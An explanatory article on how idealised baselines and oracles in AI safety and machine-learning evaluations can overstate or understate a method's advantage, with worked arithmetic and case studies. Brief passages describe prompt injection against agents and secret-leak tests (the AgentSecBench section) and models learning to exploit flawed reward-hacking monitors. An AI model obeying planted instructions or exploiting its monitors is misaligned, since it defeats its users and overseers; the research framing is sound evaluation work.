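# Idealised baselines in AI safety evaluations and how they can overstate a method's advantage

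## What an idealised baseline is and how it can distort a comparison

AI safety researchers develop methods for making AI systems less likely to cause harm, such as training procedures, filters for training data, and programs that monitor a system's output for signs of trouble. To test whether a method works, they compare it with an alternative, called the baseline. The baseline may be the same system without the new method, an older method, or a simple technique that a competent engineer would try first. A score means little without a baseline. For example, a detector that catches 80% of harmful answers is impressive if the best existing detector catches 50%, but disappointing if a list of forbidden words catches 85%.

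An idealised baseline is a comparison condition that relies on information or circumstances that would not be available in deployment (the use of a system in the real world). Safety experiments often include a data filter that never errs, a model trained only on correct answers, or a monitor (a classifier or model that flags unwanted behaviour in another model's outputs or internal activations) with access to the truth. Researchers have good reasons to include such conditions, but treating their results as forecasts for deployment can make a new method seem better than it is or make a useful method look like a failure.

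### One request, four models

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. A good answer has to mention that whole cherry tomatoes can choke a child that young. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use this request to illustrate how language models often fail to mention relevant safety facts that were in their training. They train one copy of a model, which sees only the question, to answer as a second copy would after reading the safety fact. They trained the model on facts about subjects such as medicines and chemicals, then tested it on 50 safety facts about different subjects, namely children, animals and the outdoors.

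Han and colleagues used three other models for comparison. The first was the untrained model. The second was trained with the more usual technique, imitating answers written in advance by a copy that had read the fact. A developer could release either of these, and the better of the two is the deployable baseline, meaning the best alternative that someone could use with the information available in deployment. The third, which they call the "Teacher Cheat Oracle", was the untrained model with the matching safety fact pasted into its instructions before every question. For example, when a parent asks about cherry tomatoes, its instructions already state that children under 24 months should not eat them uncut.

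No real chatbot gets this help, because nobody knows in advance which fact the next question will call for. The experimenters knew because their dataset pairs every question with its fact. Correct answers that an experimenter already has for a dataset are called ground-truth labels, and an oracle is a component that is always right because it consults them. In the cherry tomato case, the oracle is right about which fact matters, though the model may still ignore the fact. Han and colleagues state that theirs is not a deployable defence. They report it as an upper bound on the safety knowledge already in the model, and use it to measure how much of that knowledge training brings out. If they had offered the pasted fact as their method, its measured lead over the untrained model would have been accurate, but parents using a real chatbot would not have benefited.

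Ground truth is sometimes itself an idealisation. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that the true labels may be unobservable, in which case researchers use human annotations instead. An "oracle" built on those annotations repeats the annotators' mistakes. "Oracle" also has an unrelated meaning in AI safety, where it can refer to an AI system that only answers questions, as in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017).

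### Who receives the ideal information

An experimenter can give the ideal information to the competing method, the method under test, or both. This choice affects which method the comparison favours.

An experiment in a toy world shows a comparison in which only the competitor is idealised. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) studied a training technique that confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. In one test, they trained an agent to move around a five-by-five grid with two kinds of goal square, "diamond" and "ghost", and wanted it to head only for diamonds. The training signal revealed which kind of square the agent had reached in only some of the episodes. They compared their technique with a filter that anyone in that position could use, which kept only the episodes with a known outcome, and with an oracle filter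 that could see the outcome of every episode. They concluded that their technique wins where information is scarce, but limited the claim to "feasible baselines", which exclude the oracle filter. Losing to the oracle filter would not have made the technique a bad choice, because nobody could use that filter in practice. The same paper uses perfect data filtering as a "gold standard" for removing unwanted knowledge from a language model.

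Giving the ideal information to the method is riskier. *Amplitude-Only FFN Intervention for Tool-Structured LLM Inference* (2026) tested a set of candidate adjustments to the strength of signals inside language models that use software tools. When the researchers picked the right candidate after seeing how the answers had scored, one model gained 6.87 percentage points. The same model lost 0.11 points when they settled on a single candidate using the training data, so all of the apparent improvement depended on seeing the scores first. The paper rightly concludes that a large oracle gap beside a weak realistic result means the research problem remains unsolved.

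Sometimes both methods in a comparison get ideal information. Two training schemes might both use a monitor that is always right, or two detectors might be tested on the same unusually tidy data. This is a fair test of which method makes better use of perfect information, but the same method may not win when the information is imperfect, because two methods seldom depend on the information to the same degree.

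### The arithmetic

Let M be the score of the method and B the score of the baseline, with higher scores better, and measure each one twice: with ideal information and with the information that deployment would provide. The ideal gain is M(ideal) − B(ideal). The realistic gain is M(real) − B(real). The overstatement is the difference between them:

overstatement = [M(ideal) − B(ideal)] − [M(real) − B(real)]

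Rearranging the same four numbers gives a more useful form:

overstatement = [M(ideal) − M(real)] − [B(ideal) − B(real)]

The overstatement of a method's advantage equals the drop in the method's score from the ideal setting to deployment, minus the drop in the baseline's score. It depends only on the size of these drops, not on how high the scores are. If both scores fall sharply but by the same amount, the comparison doesn't overstate the method's advantage, although both the method and the baseline may be unfit for use.

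Suppose a method scores 90 and a baseline scores 80 when both have ideal information, but without it the method falls to 70 and the baseline to 76. The method loses 20 points and the baseline loses 4, so the ideal comparison overstates the method's advantage by 16 points. Without ideal information, the method's 10-point lead becomes a 6-point deficit, and a developer who adopted it because of the ideal comparison would have made the system worse.

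The baseline can also depend more on ideal conditions than the method does. Suppose that in deployment the method falls only from 85 to 82, while the baseline falls from 90 to 70. The method is 5 points behind in the ideal comparison but 12 points ahead in deployment. The overstatement is 3 − 20 = −17, so the ideal comparison understates the method's advantage by 17 points. Techniques designed for poor information are likely to show this pattern. When Cloud and colleagues labelled only part of the text they wanted a model to forget, their technique outperformed the filter that had been the gold standard under full labelling.

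Four scores allow four pairings, and a published table may contain any of them.

| Pairing | Method 90→70, baseline 80→76 | Method 85→82, baseline 90→70 |
|---|---|---|
| Both ideal | +10 | −5 |
| Both realistic | −6 | +12 |
| Ideal method, realistic baseline | +14 | +15 |
| Realistic method, ideal baseline | −10 | −8 |

Only the row where both the method and the baseline are realistic shows what a developer would gain in practice. Comparing an ideal method with a realistic baseline overstates that gain by the amount the method loses under realistic conditions, which is 20 points in the first example and 3 in the second. Comparing a realistic method with an ideal baseline understates the gain, by 4 points in the first example and 20 in the second.

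Using an ideal competitor therefore does not, by itself, inflate a method's raw advantage. As long as better information helps the baseline, which it normally does, the ideal competitor outperforms any real alternative and makes the method look worse than it should. A reader who saw only the −8 in the right-hand column might abandon a method that beats everything available by 12 points. If a method beats an ideal competitor with no ideal help of its own, the reader can treat the result as conservative.

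The formula also shows why careful reading cannot correct a comparison made with ideal information. The ideal scores in the two examples, 90 against 80 and 85 against 90, do not indicate how far each method's score will fall without that information, so someone has to measure the falls.

### Six routes to an overstated advantage

A perfect competitor makes a method's advantage look smaller in the raw comparison, so any overstatement must come from elsewhere. Most of it arises in six ways.

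- The method shares the oracle, as in the self-correction experiments that Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, re-examined, where the correct answer decided when a model should stop revising its own.
- Researchers choose a method's settings with labels that the method is supposed to do without, and then compare it with baselines that had no such help, a comparison that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, call invalid.
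- Nearness to a flawed reference counts as success, so that a method earns credit for resembling an "ideal" model that still has the fault the method was meant to remove.
- A low ceiling inflates a normalised score, because the same result covers more of a shorter distance.
- Simulated errors are too harmless: experimenters degrade a perfect monitor by flipping its verdicts at random, while real monitors have systematic flaws that a model can learn to exploit, as happened in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.
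- Test data are too clean, which is why Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual datasets can give overoptimistic results for methods that draw truthful answers from a model.

A low ceiling inflates a ratio rather than the difference in the formula above. Researchers often place a score on a scale where a weak reference, the floor, marks 0 and a strong reference, the ceiling, marks 1. One such measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the method's score minus the floor, divided by the ceiling minus the floor. If the floor is 60 and the method scores 72, a ceiling of 90 gives a PGR of 12/30, or 40%. Lowering the ceiling to 74 raises the PGR to 12/14, or 86%, even though the method and its score are unchanged.

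Differences of that size occur in practice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) concerns policies for deciding which items are worth paying human annotators to label. On two datasets, the same policy recovered 35–41% of the gain of an oracle that knew every label beforehand, but 83–93% of the gain of a model of the ordinary type fitted directly to the evaluation data. Neither the oracle nor the fitted model is available in deployment. Both ranges are correct, but a reader who saw only one would form a very different opinion of the policy depending on which it was.

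### What ideal settings are good for

Ideal conditions are still worth testing first, because they can show whether a mechanism works at all. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a language model acts in a simulated environment and has to infer a set of safety rules from only a yes-or-no warning after each step. The paper lists the ways in which its source of warnings is ideal: it matches the true measure of safety, it responds immediately, and nobody is using it to mislead the agent. If the agent had failed to infer sensible rules from these warnings, there would have been little point in trying worse ones. Success is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how much worse the warnings can get before the method fails.

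The researchers partly addressed that question by adding false alarms. Each harmless step triggered a warning with some probability p, and the agent could not tell it from a genuine one. Every dangerous step still triggered a warning, so the experiment did not test a monitor that misses dangerous steps, which is often the worse defect for safety.

Ideal conditions can also isolate one component of a system. In Cloud and colleagues' grid experiment, the ordinary filter never learned the task, however long it trained. This had two possible causes. The filter had few episodes to learn from, and those episodes were unrepresentative because they included only cases where the agent had finished on a square with a visible label. The oracle filter separated these causes by discarding data to match the same scarcity while still drawing on episodes of every kind. It eventually learned the task, so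 scarcity alone does not explain the ordinary filter's failure. No deployable baseline could have shown this. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) isolates label quality in a similar way, by randomly flipping correct labels to measure how a data filter's performance declines as its labels get worse.

An idealised baseline can also bound what is attainable. In research on algorithm selection, where a program must pick the most suitable solver for each problem, papers conventionally report the "virtual best solver", an oracle that always picks correctly, alongside the selector that could actually be run. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (2026), which audited such reporting, cites work that explicitly labels the oracle as a bound. If the selector already performs close to the oracle, better selection can add little, and effort should go into better solvers.

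A bound of this kind can be true but far too generous, partly because it includes luck. Suppose two language models each have an even chance of answering a certain question correctly, independently of each other. An oracle that sees both answers and picks a correct one whenever there is one will succeed 75% of the time. A router, which must choose a model before either answers, can succeed at most 50% of the time. The 25-point gap is due to chance, so better routing can't close it. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) formally separates these two quantities and concludes that an oracle can be a useful reference without being a target for a deployable router.

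Adding more options makes the problem worse. *Oracle headroom without signal* (2026) shows this for programs that estimate a person's heart rate from thermal images. The oracle there takes K candidate estimates and keeps whichever is closest to the true rate. If the candidates are independent of one another and of the truth, and F(t) is the probability that a single candidate lands within t of the true rate, the oracle's expected error is the integral of (1 − F(t))^K over all t from zero upwards. This shrinks as K grows even when the candidates are pure noise. Suppose the candidates are random numbers spread evenly between 40 and 160 beats per minute, and the true rate is 100. A single guess misses by 30 beats on average, and the best of K guesses misses by 60/(K + 1), which is 10 beats with five guesses, 5 with eleven and 1 with fifty-nine. The drop from 30 to 1 comes entirely from the number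 of guesses, so it would be wrong to report it as room for improvement. Researchers should compare an oracle's gap with the gap that random candidates would produce before calling it "headroom".

### The ideal as a definition of security

Cryptographers often use an ideal to define what makes a protocol secure, rather than as a competing method. They imagine a perfectly trustworthy party that performs the task and reveals only what it should. The real protocol is secure if an observer cannot distinguish its results from those of the imaginary party.

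Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, carry this real/ideal comparison over to AI agents, language models that read documents and operate software tools on a user's behalf. An attacker can plant instructions in a document, hoping that the agent will obey them. In the ideal execution, an oracle receives the user's instruction and whatever outside information the user has a right to, and never receives the planted commands, other people's secrets or the names of forbidden tools. In the real execution, the model receives everything that the defence lets through. The measure is the difference between the two in the probability of a violation:

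gap = | Pr(violation, real) − Pr(violation, ideal) |

If the ideal oracle never commits a violation, the second term is zero and the gap equals the real system's failure rate. The oracle then adds nothing to any defence's score, so it cannot make one defence look better than another.

The same experiments do contain an idealisation that can overstate a method's advantage. One test places one customer's secret among records retrieved for another and counts how often the model reveals it. The model revealed the secret in 3 of 16 attacks with no defence, in 9 with a defence that wrapped the outside text in warning markers, and in none with a defence that removed every record labelled as another customer's. Those labels were always correct. In a real system, as Alpay and Alpay acknowledge, a record may carry the wrong label or mix permitted material with forbidden material, and the secret would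 then reach the model. The record-removing defence would become less effective, while the warning markers would be unaffected because they don't use the labels. The lead of 9 leaks to none, measured on 16 attacks against two small models, is therefore the largest the record-removing defence could have.

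## Choosing a method's settings with labels it is supposed to do without

Almost every machine-learning method has settings that someone must choose, such as how long to train, how to word a prompt, or which layer of a network a detector should read. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, which is a set of labelled examples kept apart from the training data. This is sound practice when labels are plentiful, but it becomes a hidden idealisation when a method's appeal is that it needs few labels or none, because a developer who lacked labels could not have made the same choice.

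### How choosing a setting uses the labels

A method that uses validation labels to choose its settings has used those labels, even if it never trains on them. Suppose a method answers ten yes-or-no questions by simulating coin tosses, and its only setting is the random seed. A researcher tries 1,024 seeds, scores each against the correct answers and keeps the best. There is a 63% chance that at least one seed gets all ten questions right, in which case the chosen seed reproduces the answer key without any training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue more generally that selecting settings is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, since any parameter of a model could be treated as a setting.

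Ordinary tuning is less extreme, and it can raise a score in two ways. One is luck. Suppose k settings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher scores each on n validation examples. Each score carries a random error with standard deviation σ = √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is 4 percentage points when n is 100. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, then

expected best score ≈ 80% + σ × m(k)

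where m(k) is the average maximum of k random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Settings tried (k) | m(k) | Expected best score, 100 examples | Expected best score, 7,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 84.7% | 80.6% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90.0% | 81.2% |

If a researcher tries 20 settings on 100 examples and keeps the best, the expected score is about 87.5% for a method that is right 80% of the time. The inflation is usually smaller in practice, because all the settings are tested on the same examples and tend to fail on the same ones. Testing the chosen setting on fresh examples brings the expected score back to 80%. The same arithmetic applies to anyone who keeps the best of many attempts, including attempts by automated research agents.

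Testing the chosen setting on fresh data does not correct the overstatement when the settings really differ in accuracy. Suppose five settings have true accuracies of 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90%. With 7,000 validation labels, the researcher will almost certainly find the best one, and a fresh test will confirm that it scores 90%. A developer without labels has to pick blindly and gets 80% on average. The extra 10 points are real, but that developer has no way to get them. A larger validation set reduces the role of luck but makes this problem worse, because the researcher finds the best setting more reliably.

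### Semi-supervised learning: more labels for tuning than for training

In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) examined methods that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Researchers usually tested such methods by taking a fully labelled dataset and discarding most of the training labels, but they often kept all the validation labels. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, many papers trained on 1,000 labels and tuned on about 7,000, though anyone who had those 7,000 labels in practice would train on them.

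Researchers often took less care with the baseline, a model trained on the labelled examples alone. Two papers that used apparently the same baseline model reported accuracies for it up to 15% apart. Oliver and colleagues therefore built every method on the same network and gave each one, including the baseline, 1,000 rounds of automated tuning.

One of the methods was the Π-Model, which penalises a network for giving different outputs when it processes the same unlabelled image twice with random variations. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, an earlier paper reported that the Π-Model cut the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36% with 4,000 labels. When Oliver and colleagues tuned the baseline and the Π-Model equally, they found that the Π-Model cut the error rate from 20.26% to 16.37%, a gain of 3.9 points instead of 22.5. Tuning may not explain all of this difference,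 because they also used a different network and warned against comparing their results directly with earlier ones. Still, 14.6 of the 18.6 lost points came from a stronger baseline and 4.0 from a weaker result for the Π-Model.

Semi-supervised learning still helped. The best combination tested had an error rate of 13.13% on CIFAR-10, and on SVHN it cut the error rate from 12.83% to 5.35%. But a network first trained on a different labelled dataset and then fine-tuned on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels did better on CIFAR-10, with an error rate of 12.09%, and needed no unlabelled images or special tuning. Papers in the field rarely reported this deployable baseline.

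Equal tuning made the comparison fairer, but all the methods still had the oversized validation set. To see what a realistic one would allow, Oliver and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of n independent results is likely to stray from its true value. To be 95% confident that a measured error rate is within one percentage point of the truth, a researcher needs

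n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

validation examples. Many of the methods differed by about a point or less. The inequality is conservative, and comparing two methods on the same examples can need fewer of them, so they also ran an experiment. They scored models trained on 1,000 SVHN labels on many small validation sets. With 100 examples in each set, they could not reliably tell the methods apart, even when they looked only at differences between methods on the same set.

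They recommended using the same network for every method, reporting well-tuned baselines, and avoiding heavy tuning on validation sets that no user would have. They argued that a method that needs such tuning for each new task will be unusable where labels are scarce.

### Domain generalisation: choosing settings on the test domain

In domain generalisation, a model trains on data from several sources, called domains, and must then work on a domain it has never seen. It might learn from photographs and paintings, for instance, and then face cartoons. Labels from the new domain are exactly what the task withholds, which leaves no obvious way to choose settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some papers did not explain how they had done it, and compared three approaches:

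- Training-domain validation holds back part of each training domain and keeps the setting that scores best on those parts.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains a model several times, omitting a different training domain each time, and keeps the setting with the best average score on the omitted domains.
- Test-domain validation, which they call the oracle method, keeps the setting that scores best on labelled examples from the test domain.

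They ran nine algorithms on seven image datasets, trying 20 random settings for each algorithm and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. One of the nine was plain training, which pools the domains and minimises the total error. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last two columns cover Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted handwritten digits where the link between colour and label changes between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a specialised method that looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across domains.

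| How settings were chosen | Plain training, all datasets | Best specialised method, all datasets | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain validation (oracle) | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On average, no specialised method beat plain training by more than one point under any of the three approaches. Tuning on the test domain (the oracle) mattered most on Colored MNIST. A paper that tuned IRM on the test domain and plain training on the training domains would report a lead of 18.2 points for IRM. IRM leads by 11.7 points when both methods use the oracle, but trails by 0.2 points when both use training-domain validation. The oracle comparison therefore overstates IRM's advantage by 11.9 points even though both methods get the same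 help, because losing the oracle lowers IRM's score by 18.4 points and plain training's by only 6.5.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a domain generalisation method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings. They accepted oracle results for methods still in development, provided researchers label them as such and limit access to the test domain. In their study, they allowed themselves 20 queries to the test domain per algorithm, one for each setting, and did not use it to decide when to stop training. Such limits can make oracle results too low, because they reduce the number of settings a researcher can consider.

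### Few-shot learning: prompts worth many examples

By 2021, large language models appeared to learn new tasks from a handful of examples in a prompt. Their accuracy depended heavily on the prompt's wording, which researchers often chose using many more labelled examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how well the models performed when only those few examples were available.

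In their main test, nine models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, completed factual statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was". The test covered 41 kinds of fact, with about 12 candidate prompts for each. They chose among the prompts in two ways, using only five labelled examples. Cross-validation hides each example in turn and measures how well the model predicts it from the other four. The minimum description length method measures how well the model predicts each example from those before it.

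Both methods chose prompts that scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, which the researchers had identified from accuracy on held-out data. They recovered only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. Some of that gap will be luck, since the researchers used the same accuracy figures to pick the best prompt and to score it. But selection using five examples was unreliable even compared with an average prompt. It had roughly a 27% chance of choosing a prompt that scored about 13 points lower, and using up to 40 examples brought no consistent improvement.

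Perez and colleagues then examined ADAPET, the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. ADAPET trains on 32 examples, but its designers had tuned it on validation data. Perez and colleagues chose two of its settings from 16 combinations. ADAPET's average score was 77.2 when they used validation labels to choose and 73.0 when they used cross-validation on the 32 examples. An average combination scored 73.9, so cross-validation did slightly worse than a random pick. With cross-validation, ADAPET also scored below two earlier methods, PET at 74.1 and iPET at 76.8. That ranking should be treated with some caution because the earlier methods kept their published scores. Their designers reported choosing settings by educated guess, but Perez and colleagues doubted that anyone could have designed such sophisticated methods without consulting validation results.

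Their remedy is to count every label that influenced any decision, including the choice of prompt, training objective or network design. Researchers should report all the prompts and settings they considered, ideally test the final method only once, and avoid settings that earlier work tuned on the same benchmark. If they tune a method on a large validation set, they should compare it with ordinary training on the training and validation labels combined.

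### The same fault in safety detectors

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike a model's training data so that a person or another system can step in. Developers cannot know these inputs in advance, but researchers often tune detectors using examples of them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that earlier studies occasionally tuned on the test samples themselves.

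 *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* instead tunes on unfamiliar classes that do not appear in the test.

Even separate samples can mislead if they come from the same dataset as the test samples. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared two procedures. The usual one fits a detector on half of an unfamiliar dataset and tests it on the other half. The stricter one fits it on several unfamiliar datasets and tests it on another that was left out of the fitting, as would happen in deployment. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

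For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a simple linear detector scored 94.51% under the usual procedure and 74.70% under the stricter one. A reference score with no settings to tune reached 80.84%, so the detector's apparent lead of 13.7 points became a deficit of 6.1 under the stricter procedure. For classifiers trained on the larger ImageNet dataset, the lead shrank from 9.8 points to 2.5. The detectors had largely learned to recognise particular datasets rather than unfamiliar images in general.

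These linear detectors learned directly from the extra labels, which goes further than choosing a setting. Lee and Kang also tested a detector with a single adjustable constant. Choosing the constant on the test dataset's images inflated the score by 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100. Choosing it on a separate dataset that the benchmark sets aside for validation did not inflate either score.

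Activation probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, raise a similar problem because someone must choose which layer to read. Choosing the layer on unusually clean data causes further trouble for methods that try to find truthful answers without labels. Outside safety research, *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examined models of brain recordings and found that choosing the layer on test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in one case. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output only because the researchers had chosen it on the test data.

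The effect is sometimes small. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested probes that detect false statements by language models. The best single layer, chosen with hindsight, gave an AUROC of 95.2%. The middle layer gave 94.1%, and averaging five layers chosen by cross-validation on the training data gave 95.4%. Using hidden labels to choose the layer helped little because many neighbouring layers carried the same signal.

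Researchers can also give the extra labels to a competitor. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared their own lie-detecting probe with eight earlier ones on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Ordinary validation chose very early layers for two of the earlier probes, so the researchers chose their layers using a separate set of deceptive role-play examples, which resemble the test more closely. In the harder version of the test, these two probes still scored 43.8% and 65.5%, against 97.6% for the new one. Because the two probes had this extra help, the new probe's lead over them is a conservative estimate.

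### When labelled validation data do exist

One reply is that developers often have some labelled data, so using it for tuning is realistic. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) supports this for medical images. Versions of a model that scored better on a realistically sized validation set also tended to score better on the test set, so Oliver and colleagues' pessimism about small validation sets does not hold everywhere.

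If a method's settings are chosen using labels, the baseline should be able to use those labels too. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) studied weakly supervised learning, which trains models on cheap, error-prone labels. The methods relied on a validation set with clean labels, and training directly on those labels removed most of their advantage, even with only five examples per class. The benchmark in *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) therefore counts weak supervision as useful only if it significantly outperforms a model trained on the validation labels alone.

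Using labelled validation data to choose a method's settings is fair if developers will have labels of the same kind and in similar numbers, the baseline may use them in whatever way helps it most, including for training, and the final scores come from other data. In out-of-distribution detection, the hardest condition to meet is having the same kind of labels. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that the ranking of detectors can depend on which unfamiliar dataset researchers use for tuning. Their alternative withholds some categories from the model's own training data and treats those as unfamiliar. The results were generally close to those from the benchmark's chosen tuning data, although some detectors lost about three points.

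A method's settings can also be chosen with labels from related tasks. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose layer is chosen using labelled datasets other than the one used to test it. When misbehaviour is rare, there may be too few examples for even a small validation set. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses no validation set for its main results, on the grounds that a developer with only a few examples of misalignment would need them all for training. However, its spam-detection probe reads a layer that earlier work found best for similar probes. If that work used the same dataset, the labels used there would also count under Perez and colleagues' rules.

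## Self-correction that stops when the answer is right

In self-correction, a language model answers a question, reviews its answer, and answers again. In one example from Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was asked for the total cost of $2 party bags when a quarter of the 16 invited friends would not come. It subtracted the missing quarter twice and answered $18. When told to look for problems in its answer, it found the mistake and corrected the total to $24.

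In 2023, several studies reported that self-correction greatly improved scores on reasoning tests. Some of the largest gains depended on an oracle that stopped the revision as soon as the answer was right. These studies tested reasoning rather than safety, but the effect of the idealised condition is easy to isolate in them because researchers can remove the oracle and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.

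### How the correct answer entered the loop

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) introduced a method called Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI). After the model answers, RCI prompts it to find problems with its answer, then to improve the answer accordingly. The paper's reasoning tests allowed up to two rounds of this and stopped early if the answer matched the correct one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, RCI raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 78.0% to 85.4%.

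Kim and colleagues disclosed the stopping rule and reported that performance fell without it. In their appendix, RCI without the labels lowered accuracy on seven of eight tests, including a fall from 78.0% to 72.8% on GSM8K. RCI also needed the labels to beat its main competitor on GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step. That technique scored 82.3% with no labels, which was 3.1 points below RCI with labels and 9.5 points above RCI without them.

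*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used labels in a similar way. A Reflexion agent that fails a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, a program compared each attempt with the reference answer and reported to the agent whether it was correct. Shinn and colleagues wrote that one version of the agent improved "without access to the ground truth answer". The agent did not see the answer itself, but the program's feedback showed whether each attempt matched it.

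As a control, the baseline agents could also retry the questions they had failed, but they solved none of them on later attempts. The notes therefore seem to have helped agents that were told with certainty that they had failed. A user who asks a question because they don't know the answer can't tell an agent this with certainty.

### What happened without the oracle

Huang and colleagues ran self-correction with and without oracle stopping on three tests where earlier studies had reported improvements. They used 1,319 problems from GSM8K, 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge, with five answer choices each) and 100 questions from HotpotQA. GPT-3.5 answered all of them. To save money, they gave GPT-4 a random sample of 200 questions from each of the two larger tests. The table gives accuracy in percent. The oracle runs allowed at most two rounds of revision.

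| Model and test | First answer | With oracle | No oracle, one round | No oracle, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

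Self-correction with the oracle improved every score. Without the oracle, every score after two rounds was lower than the first answer's. The first answer is the baseline and uses no labels, so removing the oracle lowers only the method's score. The oracle therefore overstates the gain by the full size of that drop, which for GPT-3.5 is 9.6 points on GSM8K and 47.9 on CommonSenseQA. The smaller GPT-4 differences are less certain, since two points on a sample of 200 is only four questions.

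Accuracy also fell when Huang and colleagues used more neutral review prompts. The original prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some, so they tried three alternatives on two other models, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo lost between 0.5 and 3.5 points depending on the prompt. Huang and colleagues accepted that someone might find a prompt that improved accuracy on a particular benchmark, but argued that the search would itself use labelled examples. Perez and colleagues raised the same objection about prompts for few-shot learning.

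### Why oracle stopping can only help

Revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that a round of revision repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. After one round,

accuracy without the oracle = a + (1 − a)r − as

accuracy with the oracle = a + (1 − a)r

The oracle removes the last term, because the model never gets to revise a right answer. Accuracy therefore cannot fall, however bad the model is at judging its own work. Without the oracle, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by 37.7 points in one round, so the model must have abandoned at least about half of its right answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them.

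Without an oracle, revision improves accuracy only if (1 − a)r is greater than as, or equivalently if

r / s > a / (1 − a)

A model that starts at 75.8% accuracy improves through revision only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 3.1 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. For GPT-4, which starts at 95.5% on GSM8K, the required ratio is 21. The more accurate a model already is, the more reliably it must recognise its right answers for revision to help. Oracle stopping removes this requirement by ending revision once the answer is right, even though Huang and colleagues regard preventing such harmful changes as the key to successful self-correction.

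### Guessing with the same oracle

The first version of the paper by Huang and colleagues included a simple control, which replaced the model's revisions with blind guesses and kept the oracle. If the first answer to a five-option question is wrong, four options remain, and a guess has a one in four chance of being right. If that fails too, the next guess has a one in three chance. Two guesses therefore find the answer to half of the questions that the model first got wrong:

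75.8 + 24.2 × 2/4 = 87.9

GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% when it reviewed its own answers, only 1.8 points more than guessing. GPT-4 scored 85.5%, which was worse than the 91.0% from guessing. After four rounds, guessing scores 100% because it has eliminated every wrong option.

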